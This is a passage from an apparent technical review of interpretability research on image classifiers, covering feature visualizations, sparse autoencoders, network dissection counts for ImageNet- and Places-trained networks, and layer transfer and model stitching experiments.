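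Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task of this kind. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90×90-pixel square of uniform colour. The square hid the region that mattered most to the unit in one copy and the region that mattered least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

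People recruited online were right 67% of the time after seeing visualizations and 66% to 67% of the time after seeing photographs or mixtures of the two. Without any examples, they were still right 60% of the time. A rule that ignores the unit and always picks the copy with the main object uncovered would score 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. A square of fixed size often covers too much or too little of the relevant feature, which limits how well anyone can score. Even so, if visualizations make causes clearer to people, they should have had an advantage here, and Zimmermann and colleagues found none.

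A more basic doubt is whether a network processes these artificial images in the same way as photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, began by showing that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a few units to InceptionV1 that distinguish photographs from feature visualizations and switch between two responses. A unit for feathers, for example, could still respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. They could also make visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they scrambled the visualizations of the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

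Nobody is likely to have tampered with the networks in ordinary research, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the unmodified InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class. They fed a unit's visualization back into the network and compared the resulting activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third. A visualization of "cat" therefore activates the "cat" unit mostly through different activations in earlier layers than a photograph of a cat does.

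This result applies most directly to visualizations of whole classes. A visualization for a wheel detector in a middle layer passes through fewer layers, and the experiment did not test that case. But Geirhos and colleagues also prove more generally that knowing which image activates a unit most, and how strongly, is not enough to determine how the unit responds to other images, unless one already knows a good deal about the function it computes. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and only in combination with other evidence, such as photographs.

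The curve detectors meet this standard because tests with drawn curves and hand-set weights support them independently of any visualization. The evidence for wheel and ear detectors is weaker because it relies more on visualizations and on the photographs that most activate each detector.

### Units that mix several features

Researchers can't read a circuit of polysemantic units from its weights the way they can with the curves. If a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. Olah and colleagues regarded this as a major obstacle and hoped that someone would find a way to separate such units into features with one meaning each.

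Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on activations from the network's first five layers, using ImageNet photographs. In mixed3b, several of the features they found closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles for which the family had no dedicated unit. Gorton confirmed this with the same test used on the units, drawing curves of many angles and radii and recording the response. Autoencoders are not told to look for curves, so the fact that they found them again is evidence against the suspicion that the original researchers had read curves into the units.

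Another unit in mixed3b responded to curves at two very different angles, which made it a likely case of superposition. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each angle and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, as one would expect if the network stores the two curves separately.

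One unit in mixed3b responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-edge detector, both at the same angle. The general feature could be useful for almost any collection of photographs. The fur feature is more likely to depend on a training set full of animals, although Gorton did not compare training sets. If it does, specialised features begin to form in the fifth layer, well before detectors for whole heads and cars, and may share units there with general features.

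Gorton describes the work as an early report of examples, not a systematic test. From the fourth layer on, each layer of InceptionV1 consists of parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. Gorton trained the autoencoders for the fourth and fifth layers on one branch at a time, which rested on the questionable assumption that each feature lies within a single branch. A later experiment on all the branches of mixed3b together showed that many features extend over several of them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5×5 kernels. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the first results for them remain valid, but training on single branches must have left other features undetected.

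A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports examples of superposition across layers and notes that there is still no picture of the whole network. For curves, the evidence from an automatic search, drawn stimuli and readable weights all agrees. Nobody has yet repeated that combination of evidence for wheels and floppy ears.

### When the detectors form during training

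The earliest layers of a network detect edges, but finding out whether the network also learns to detect edges first requires looking at it during training. Researchers measure training in steps or epochs. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of images, and an epoch is one pass through the training set.

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for 70 epochs. For a random selection of units in each layer, they recorded the strongest activation at eight points between the first and the 64th epoch and traced it back to a pattern of pixels. In the lower layers, these patterns settled within a few epochs. In the upper layers, they developed only after 40 to 50. The researchers judged this by eye, and they point out that the strongest activation may suddenly come from a different photograph, which makes the pattern jump. A unit in an upper layer could therefore look unsettled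 for longer than it really is.

Zhou and colleagues used a stricter criterion on a different network, AlexNet. They saved copies of it as it trained on Places205 and applied network dissection to the last convolutional layer of each copy. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear at about 10,000 steps. With batches of 256 images, that is 2.56 million images, or slightly more than one pass through the training set. The standard training run lasted 300,000 steps, or about 32 passes.

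The first part detectors appeared after about one epoch in one network, while the upper layers of the other took 40 or more epochs to settle. Both findings can be true, because a unit can start to match a concept early and keep changing for a long time. Edge detectors may form only slightly earlier than part detectors. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt found that AlexNet's edge filters formed between the 1,000th and the 10,000th training step, just before the first part detectors appeared in the Places network, if the steps are comparable.

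Some units changed what they detected during training, and Zhou and colleagues followed six of them individually. Two detected roads at first, and one of these later became a car detector and the other an aeroplane detector. Cars stand on roads and aeroplanes on tarmac, so both units may have first detected the surroundings, which are large and uniform, and later the object itself. Another unit matched snowy mountains as early as step 2,446. The researchers found no sign that units in this layer generally start as texture detectors and then become object detectors, which would mirror the order from earlier to later layers.

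Units also change when the training images change. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365. A detector for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors began responding to horses and cows, which are common in scene classes such as pastures. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that resembled the old one in shape (47 units), texture (31) or colour (18). When a network trained on Places365 was trained further on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. The new images and labels evidently determine much of what a unit ends up detecting, but what it detected before limits how its concept changes.

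### Tracking features through a vision transformer

Single units are awkward to follow because a feature may move to other units or layers. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features instead. They trained a small 12-layer transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted sparse autoencoders with 960 candidate features to every layer at many epochs. They examined only the class token, an extra list of numbers that the transformer carries alongside the patches and uses to compute the label.

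To find out whether feature k from one epoch and layer exists at another, they compared activations over the 50,000 test images:

r = max( ρ(zₖ, zₖ′), maxⱼ ρ(zₖ, yⱼ) )

In this formula, zₖ is the list of the feature's activations, and ρ is a rank correlation, which is high if two lists put the images in a similar order. The researchers compute zₖ′ by applying the original autoencoder to the activations at the other epoch and layer. The lists yⱼ come from an autoencoder trained independently on those activations, and the formula uses only the best match among them. A feature may therefore count as present even if the network represents it by a different direction at that epoch and layer.

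Järve and colleagues used these scores to compute the average layer in which each feature was detectable, and how this layer shifted over the feature's lifetime. They call a feature migratory if it moves by more than one layer, and stable if it moves by less than half a layer and at least 70% of its presence lies within one layer of its main location. Neither category includes features that are spread over many layers.

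At most about 4% of the features from any one epoch and layer moved towards later layers. Many more moved towards earlier layers, mostly early in training, by an average of about 2.5 layers where the shift was largest. A larger share of features became stable in the deeper layers than in the early layers, and they did so sooner.

Zeiler and Fergus used a different measure, which may explain why their result looks like the reverse of this one. They judged whether the pattern that activates a unit had taken its final form, while Järve and colleagues measure whether a feature stays near the same layer. An edge feature could take its final form in the first epoch and still count as unstable, because it later becomes detectable one or two layers closer to the input. Similarly, Järve and colleagues found that some features from early layers and early epochs persisted through much of training without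 being stable in this sense. Zhou and colleagues instead kept to a fixed layer and checked whether each unit matched a concept that people had marked.

The training settings may have contributed too. Järve and colleagues used a common technique that lowers the learning rate by a quarter with each layer towards the input. The first layer therefore learned at about 4% of the rate of the twelfth, which could by itself delay the early layers. Edges are also unlikely to appear in the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, while the patch tokens carry local detail. The ImageNet results come from a single training run.

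Their counts of class-specific features are easier to relate to the training data. They call a feature class-specific if, over the images where it is active, its activation is more than twice as high for one ImageNet class as for any other.

| Epoch | Class-specific features | All active features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 1,308 | 31% |
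| 300 | 461 | 1,406 | 33% |

The number of class-specific features rose more than sixfold, partly because more features were active. Their share roughly quadrupled, with most of the change in the first 100 epochs. Features for small groups of related classes also rose, from none to 42. A network trained on class labels would plausibly produce more and more features tied to single classes. Class-specific features are not the same as part detectors, however. A wheel detector responds to cars, bicycles and tractors, and a floppy-ear detector to dozens of breeds, so both would probably fall into the large remainder that the table leaves out.

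To test whether training set size matters, Järve and colleagues repeated the procedure on Mixed 10, a selection of 77,060 ImageNet images in ten broad classes. The general pattern of migration was similar, but movement towards earlier layers was concentrated in the early layers for ImageNet and in the later layers for Mixed 10. Features that responded to many classes were mostly in the deeper layers with ImageNet and in the early layers with Mixed 10.

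Mixed 10 differs from ImageNet in more than the number of images, so neither the similarity nor the differences can be attributed to that number. Mixed 10 has ten labels instead of 1,000, and the researchers note that its test set of 2,700 images, instead of 50,000, makes the measurements noisier. The labels alone could explain the second difference, because an autoencoder with 960 candidates can easily give each of ten classes its own feature but cannot do so for 1,000. Isolating the effect of size would require training networks on random subsets of ImageNet with the original labels and testing them all on the same images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used similar subsets of JFT to measure accuracy.

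## Counting detectors in networks trained on objects and on scenes

The dog-head and car circuits come from one network trained on ImageNet, so they cannot show what another training set would have produced. To find out, researchers have trained networks of the same design, some on objects and others on scenes, then labeled as many units as they could in each and counted the labels.

### Naming units by hand

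In an early comparison of this kind, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used two networks similar to AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places205. They ran about 200,000 new images through both, roughly half showing objects and half showing scenes, and found the 100 images that activated each layer most. The networks had similar preferences in the second layer, where 55% of the object network's top images and 47% of the scene network's came from ImageNet. In the last layer before the output, the figures were 78% and 24%.

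They then showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly. The workers described in their own words what the regions had in common, marked those that did not fit, and said whether the description referred to a simple element, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. The researchers kept units for which more than 75% of the regions fitted, which left about 60% of the units in each layer. In both networks, the early layers responded mainly to colours and simple elements. In the later layers, the scene network had more units for objects and whole scenes, while the object network had more units for object parts.

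The last convolutional layer has 256 units in each network. In the object network, 15 of them detected dogs and several more detected dogs' bodies or legs. In the scene network, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 each detected a different type of lamp, while 115 did not detect objects.

In both networks, many detectors respond to components of what the labels name, which are parts for object labels and objects for scene labels. The size of things in the photographs may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of images to measure how large a region actually affects a unit in this layer, and found a width of about 70 pixels in both networks. A region of that size may contain a whole lamp in a photograph of a bedroom, but it contains only part of a dog that fills an ImageNet photograph, such as the muzzle. The experiment did not separate the effect of the labels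 from the effect of size.

### How network dissection scores a unit

Asking people about every unit becomes impractical for large networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the task using images in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts. These include objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, mostly marked pixel by pixel. A program added eleven colours.

The method first runs all the images through the network and records one unit's activation at every position. It sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It then enlarges the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of each image and selects the pixels above the threshold. If M is this selected region and L is the region that people marked with a given concept, the score is their intersection over union (IoU):

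IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels, summed over all images with labels of the relevant type. A unit counts as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after its highest-scoring concept. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different concepts its detectors are named after.

Suppose, for example, that a unit's selected region covers 50,000 pixels, that people marked 30,000 pixels as wheels, and that 10,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 10,000 = 70,000 pixels, so the score for "wheel" is 10,000/70,000, or 0.14. Suppose also that cars cover 400,000 pixels in total, 25,000 of them in the unit's region. The score for "car" is then 25,000/425,000, or 0.06. Both scores pass the cut-off, but the unit counts as a wheel detector because its score for "wheel" is higher.

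The cut-off is lenient. Two regions of the same size score 0.04 when just under 8% of each overlaps the other. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. A "detector" in these counts therefore need not respond reliably to one thing. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

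Human raters also judged the automatic names for units in an AlexNet trained on Places205. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of descriptions written by people. The counts are therefore more trustworthy for later layers than for early ones.

### The counts for ImageNet and Places

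In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba report the number of object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of the much deeper ResNet-152.

| Network | Training set | Units that detect objects | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
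| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

For AlexNet, training on scenes nearly doubled the number of different objects that units detected. For ResNet the difference was small, and the ImageNet version had more object units, though they covered fewer objects. Dogs were the most common object in both ImageNet networks. In the Places networks, the most common object was water for AlexNet and aeroplanes for ResNet. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses a newer labelling method, also reports that "dog" was the most common label in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with at least 146 of 2,048 units.

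The effect of the training data appears gradually from layer to layer. In Bau and colleagues' AlexNet examples, the first two layers of both networks contain detectors for colours and for textures such as stripes. The ImageNet network has detectors for muzzles and heads in its fourth layer and for wheels, cats and legs in its fifth. The Places network has detectors for trees and pedestrian crossings in its fourth layer and for beds, cars and mountains in its fifth. This fits the prediction that early layers depend little on the training data, but a list of eleven colours and 47 textures could easily miss small differences between early layers.

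Object detectors also appear later than part detectors when the training set consists of scenes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network (13 convolutional layers) trained on Places365. They used a larger list of 1,825 concepts, with a computer model instead of people marking them, and a threshold at the top 1% of activations. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 of part. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 of part.

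The sets of detectors that the two training sets produce partly overlap. Several Places365 networks have dog detectors, and the best one in ResNet-152 scores 0.216, according to the project page of Bau and colleagues. A network can therefore learn to detect dogs without labels for dogs or their breeds, although ImageNet training produces many more dog units.

The project page also reports more unique detectors in networks trained on Places365 than in those trained on Places205, and fewer in those trained on ImageNet than in either. Places365 has a third fewer images than Places205, so the number of images cannot be the only reason. The finer division into 365 scene classes may have helped.

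### Why scene labels lead to object detectors

Objects help a network recognise scenes. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues removed as much as they could from photographs without causing the scene network to misclassify them. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs, the paintings in 81% of the art galleries and the bookcase in 96% of the bookstores.

The study also tested whether the network mostly detects common objects or useful ones. Using 8,220 fully annotated scenes, the researchers counted how often each object appears and how many kinds of scene it identifies better than any other object does. The number of units that detect an object had a correlation of 0.54 with its frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness. In the theory of superposition, both frequency and importance determine whether a feature is worth representing. Usefulness was the better predictor here, but these correlations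 come from one network, and common objects are often useful too.

Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 network detects aeroplanes, although none of the network's 365 scene classes is called "aeroplane". Five of the classes have to do with aviation (airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways), but photographs of these places do not always contain an aeroplane. The unit matches aeroplanes with a score of 0.09. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on, by classifying an image as an aeroplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed value. This rule separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

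They then removed units to test whether the network uses its detectors. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four to zero reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. Results for the other classes were similar.

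The units that mattered for many classes also matched concepts better than those that mattered for one class or none. A tree detector helps to identify parks, forests and ski resorts, so training favors it over a detector for something found in only one kind of place. This fits the argument that composition is efficient because it reuses parts.

### Continuing the training on the other set

The comparisons so far involve separately trained networks. Zhou and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training an AlexNet on ImageNet or Places365, then continuing on the other dataset and following the same units. Slightly more than half of the 256 units kept their concept in each direction, 139 from ImageNet to Places365 and 135 from Places365 to ImageNet.

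The white-dog unit became a waterfall detector in stages. Its best match was "white", then "crystalline", and finally waterfalls. Another unit changed from detecting green things to detecting baseball fields. In the opposite direction, some of the new dog detectors responded to parts, such as heads and ears. One unit that had matched hair switched to dogs early on.

Of the 117 units that changed during the move to Places365, 109 kept some resemblance to their old concept:

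| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

Training apparently adapts an existing response where it can. It also reaches nearly the same final accuracy from a trained network as from random weights, and does so faster. The number of different objects detected fell and then rose when an ImageNet network was retrained on Places365, and it declined slowly when a Places365 network was retrained on ImageNet. The new data must be responsible for these shifts, since the architecture and the starting weights were the same before and after each change. But the images and labels changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

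The figure of 117 may also overstate how much the units changed. A unit is named after the concept it matches best, so if its score for "horse" drops from 0.06 to 0.05 while its score for "cow" rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the unit counts as having a new concept.

### Objectives and training settings also change the counts

The training task, as well as the training images, can affect which detectors a network forms. Among the networks that Zhou and colleagues dissected, those trained without human labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and all had far fewer detectors in total than the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. Their detectors suited the task. A network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame had units for cars and heads, which often go with particular sounds. A network that learned to restore colour to grey pictures had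 almost no colour detectors, because the task removed the colour from its input, although the training photographs were originally in colour.

Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch to caption photographs from COCO, a collection with five captions per image. Unlike the networks trained without human labels, this one developed many object detectors, presumably because captions mention objects. However, it also differed from those networks in its images, architecture and objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

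Object detectors can also form without labels or captions. Bau and colleagues examined a network that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens by imitating photographs. One of its middle layers had 19 units for objects and 41 for object parts, including parts of ovens and chairs. Units in a generator help produce objects rather than respond to them, so these counts are not directly comparable with a classifier's. Still, they suggest that training on photographs of kitchens can produce kitchen-related features even without scene labels.

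The number of detectors also depends on technical settings. Three AlexNets trained on Places205 from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors, but other changes had larger effects. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer produced many more unique detectors, with almost no change in accuracy. A fair comparison of training sets therefore requires keeping these settings fixed.

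### Whether the concept list favours Places

Network dissection can only find concepts that are on its list, and much of the list comes from photographs of scenes. The list's main source is a collection that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) describe in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*. They chose its images to cover 900 kinds of scene, and took some of them from Places. A network trained on Places therefore has an advantage, because it is tested on the kinds of pictures it was trained on and the list includes names for the things in them.

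The counting method adds to this advantage. The concept list merges synonyms and has one general label for dogs, whereas ImageNet labels each breed separately. If an ImageNet network has one unit for terriers and another for spaniels, both can only match "dog", so together they add one unique detector. The ResNet counts seem to reflect this merging, since its 858 object units match only 75 different objects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for something more specific than the listed concepts, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may score too low to count at all.

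The choice of images strongly affects the labels that units receive. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of one Places365 network twice, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, another source of the concept list. Sixty units received very different names. One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle". The researchers suspect that this happens because things appear at different rates in the two collections. Dogs, for example, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20K. Since the threshold always selects the top 0.5% of activations, a unit that responds to dogs must select mostly other things if the images contain very few dogs.

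These objections apply less to the hand-labelled study from 2014, because its images were about half objects and half scenes, and the workers could use any words they liked. It also found more object detectors in the scene network, so the concept list cannot be the only reason for that result. It is unclear how large the difference would be with a neutral list, and for ResNet, the lead of 84 to 75 is small enough that a different list might reverse it.

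### Whether the counted units are really detectors

A unit can match a concept and still be a poor detector of it. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit that looked like a monarch butterfly detector in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 correctly classified monarch images did not activate it at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images that exceeded that threshold showed something else.

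Gale and colleagues also looked at the units with the highest dissection scores for buses in three networks, one trained on ImageNet and two on Places365. On average, buses activated these units more than other objects did, but none of the units met the 2014 study's standard, that at least three-quarters of the images that activate a unit most strongly show the same thing. They conclude that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

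Part of this dispute is about how rare each object is. The aeroplane unit has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, but only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the unit is equally accurate for aeroplanes and for other objects, then in a test set with 50 images per class it would pick out about 86 of the 100 aeroplanes and about 7,200 other images. The unit can therefore have a high balanced accuracy even though about 99% of its positive responses would be wrong. But a network does not rely on one unit, and a weak clue can be useful in combination with others. Gale and colleagues themselves say that how selective a detector must be is a question of terminology.

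Another criticism is that the overlap scores are low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best examples in the original work reach an IoU of only about 0.3. For two regions of equal size, this means that 46% of each overlaps the other, so the match is better than the score may suggest but far from exact. The paper also notes that up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", and predicts that removing them all would hardly affect the network's ability to detect aeroplanes. The removal experiments in VGG-16 give some reason to doubt this, since removing 20 units was enough to bring accuracy on a class close to chance, although those units were chosen for their importance to the class and not for the concept labels they had been given.

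The most serious limit on comparing training sets by their detector counts comes from the rotation test, which mixes a network's units. Rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors in a Places205 network. Zhou and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further as the rotation increased. In ten repetitions with full rotations, the counts fell for both an ImageNet and a Places365 network. The drop was larger for Places365, which had more detectors to begin with.

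A rotation loses no information because the next layer can undo it. If f(x) is the list of activations for image x and Q is the rotation, the rotated activations are r = Qf(x), and multiplying r by the transpose of Q gives f(x) back. The count therefore depends on both which features the layer contains and whether they line up with single units. If an AlexNet trained on ImageNet has no unit for lamps, it may still represent lamps as a direction across many units. Some of the difference between 21 and 40 objects could come from how well the features line up with units.

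### Methods without a fixed list

Newer methods let researchers look for concepts without first marking where they appear in images. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to score how well each image in a collection matches each phrase in a list of any length. It then labels a unit with the phrase whose scores most closely track the unit's activation across the images. The method also works for vision transformers, and *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies it to them, keeping only labels above a minimum similarity. Because the method compares whole images, it may confuse a wheel detector with a road detector.

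La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, still compare regions, but they have a computer model mark any concept the user names. They also allow combinations such as "cat or dog", and analyse five ranges of activation separately, from weakest to strongest. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the names overlapped with those from human-marked images by 86% in the weakest range but only 56% in the strongest. Many of the differences were between closely related names, such as "CD player" and "video player". One unit had matched "trade name" and similar concepts because the list lacked "shop window", and its score improved when they added the missing concepts.

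La Rosa and Gilpin also tested a network trained only to distinguish bird species. With scene images from ADE20K, its units appeared to detect pool tables (with a score of 0.328) and cars (0.22), neither of which is relevant to telling birds apart. The pool-table score is higher than the best dog detector's score in the Places ResNet, so even a high score can be misleading if the test images are unlike the training images. When they instead used bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts, 100 participants rated the relevance of the names at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for the names from scene images.

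Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, label units without a fixed list of concepts. A language model proposes a concept for a unit, an image generator produces pictures of that concept, and the unit's response to them guides the next proposal. On average, 25% of the concepts found this way were missing from predefined vocabularies. The method improved on earlier ones by up to 0.15 for ImageNet and up to 0.05 for Places365, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the unit always responds more strongly to the named concept than to other things. The larger gain for ImageNet is consistent with fixed lists describing object networks less well than scene networks, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

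## Moving layers between networks trained on different images

The number of detectors found in a network depends on the list of concepts used and on whether features line up with single units. Transplanting layers avoids both problems because it doesn't require naming what each unit detects. Researchers connect the early layers of a network trained on one set of images to later layers that classify another set, and measure how much accuracy the combined network loses. If it loses none, the early layers provide what the new task needs, whether in single units or in combinations of them.

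### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet on each set. They then copied the first n layers of one network into a new one and froze them, so that further training could not change them. They gave the remaining layers random starting weights and trained them to classify the images in B.

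A network called A3B has three frozen layers from the network trained on A and five new layers trained on B. In general, AnB has n frozen layers from A. The control, BnB, has n frozen layers from the network trained on B and new layers also trained on B, so a change of data cannot explain any drop in its performance. A plus sign, as in AnB⁺, means that the copied layers are fine-tuned, or trained further along with the new ones.

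An ordinary network trained on one half classified 62.5% of new images correctly. The loss relative to this baseline depended on how many layers the researchers copied:

| Layers copied | From the same half (BnB) | From the other half (AnB) | Main cause of the loss in AnB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | Almost none | – |
| 3 | Some | Slight | Broken co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest | Larger | Broken co-adaptation |
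| 6 or 7 | Almost none | Larger, reaching 8 points | Features specific to A |

The losses in the BnB column were unexpected. Units in neighbouring layers adjust to one another while they train together, which Yosinski and colleagues call co-adaptation. If the fourth layer is frozen and the fifth is retrained from random weights, only the fifth can adjust, and the two layers end up working together less well than before. The problem almost disappears close to the output, where there is little left to relearn.

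Most of the loss after copying three to five layers comes from separating layers that had trained together. Features specific to A become the main cause only at the sixth layer. Without the control, one might conclude that features become specific to their dataset around the third or fourth layer.

A random split produces two similar halves. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabbies to cheetahs, and each half gets six or seven of them on average, so features for telling cats apart in A are also useful in B. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split, between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. They sorted most classes using ImageNet's hierarchy of categories and assigned the remaining 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and volcanoes with the natural ones. The loss in accuracy grew faster than with the random split as they copied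 more layers, and it reached 25 points instead of 8.

This comparison is better controlled than the one between ImageNet and Places, because both halves come from the same collection and have roughly the same number of images. But the halves still differ in both images and labels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The loss in accuracy also can't show which detectors differ. A network would do badly on natural things whether it lacked detectors for ears and muzzles or only had weak ones. A small loss is just as ambiguous, because the retrained layers can build what the task requires from any features that carry the right information.

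Layers trained on the more distant half were still much better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two layers of frozen random weights and was close to chance with three or more. This seems to conflict with Chowers and Weiss's finding that a random first layer works about as well as a trained one. Yosinski and colleagues note that their network with three random layers failed to train and that other settings might have worked better, so their result may exaggerate the advantage of learned features over random ones.

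When the copied layers kept learning, the AnB⁺ networks ended up 1.6 points more accurate on average than networks trained only on B, and 2.1 points more accurate when at least five layers were copied. Longer training does not explain this, because the BnB⁺ networks trained for just as long and gained only about 0.2 points. The AnB⁺ networks evidently retained something they had learned from A through 450,000 further training steps on B. This fits the finding that about half of AlexNet's units keep their concept when training continues on a new dataset.

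### Joining two trained networks

Retrained layers can make up for differences in the layers below them. Stitching leaves them less room to do so, because both parts stay frozen and only a small layer between them learns. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, describe the combined network as

φ₂′(E(φ₁(x))),

where x is the image, φ₁ stands for the early layers of one network and φ₂′ for the later layers of another. The stitching layer E mixes the channels of the first network into the form that the second one expects. Without it, more than 99% of the answers were wrong, because a given channel in one network has nothing to do with the channel in the same position in the other.

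Lenc and Vedaldi took the later layers from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the early layers from a similar network trained on ImageNet, Places or a mixture of the two. They trained the stitching layer on ImageNet images and labels, then measured the error rate on new ImageNet images. AlexNet alone has an error rate of 43%.

| Joined at convolutional layer | Early layers from ImageNet | From Places | From the mixture |
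|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Joining two separately trained networks causes some errors in itself, as the ImageNet column shows. Compared with that column, Places adds 0, 1, 4, 8 and 15 points of error from the first layer to the fifth, so dependence on the training data appears gradually, starting around the third layer. The mixture is never more than 3 points worse than ImageNet, so learning about scenes does little harm in itself. The Places network does worse because it has not learned from ImageNet's pictures or labels. Even in the worst case, the joined network is right 35% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

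It is less clear what a successful stitch proves. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) recommends a stitching layer with very little capacity, so that it can align two sets of features but not improve on them. The choice of task also matters. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports joining a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Always giving the most common answer on the face tasks yields 80.5% accuracy, which is 88% of the face network's own accuracy. A stitched network could therefore score well on these tasks without passing on much information.

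In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found another problem in small ResNets. They could feed a late layer's activations into a much earlier layer of another network and still get high accuracy, even though the two layers presumably hold quite different features. They suspect that the stitching layer finds activations that happen to lead to the right answer, rather than reproducing those the receiving layer normally gets. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also warns that a stitch trained on correct labels can work by producing activations unlike any that occur in the original network.

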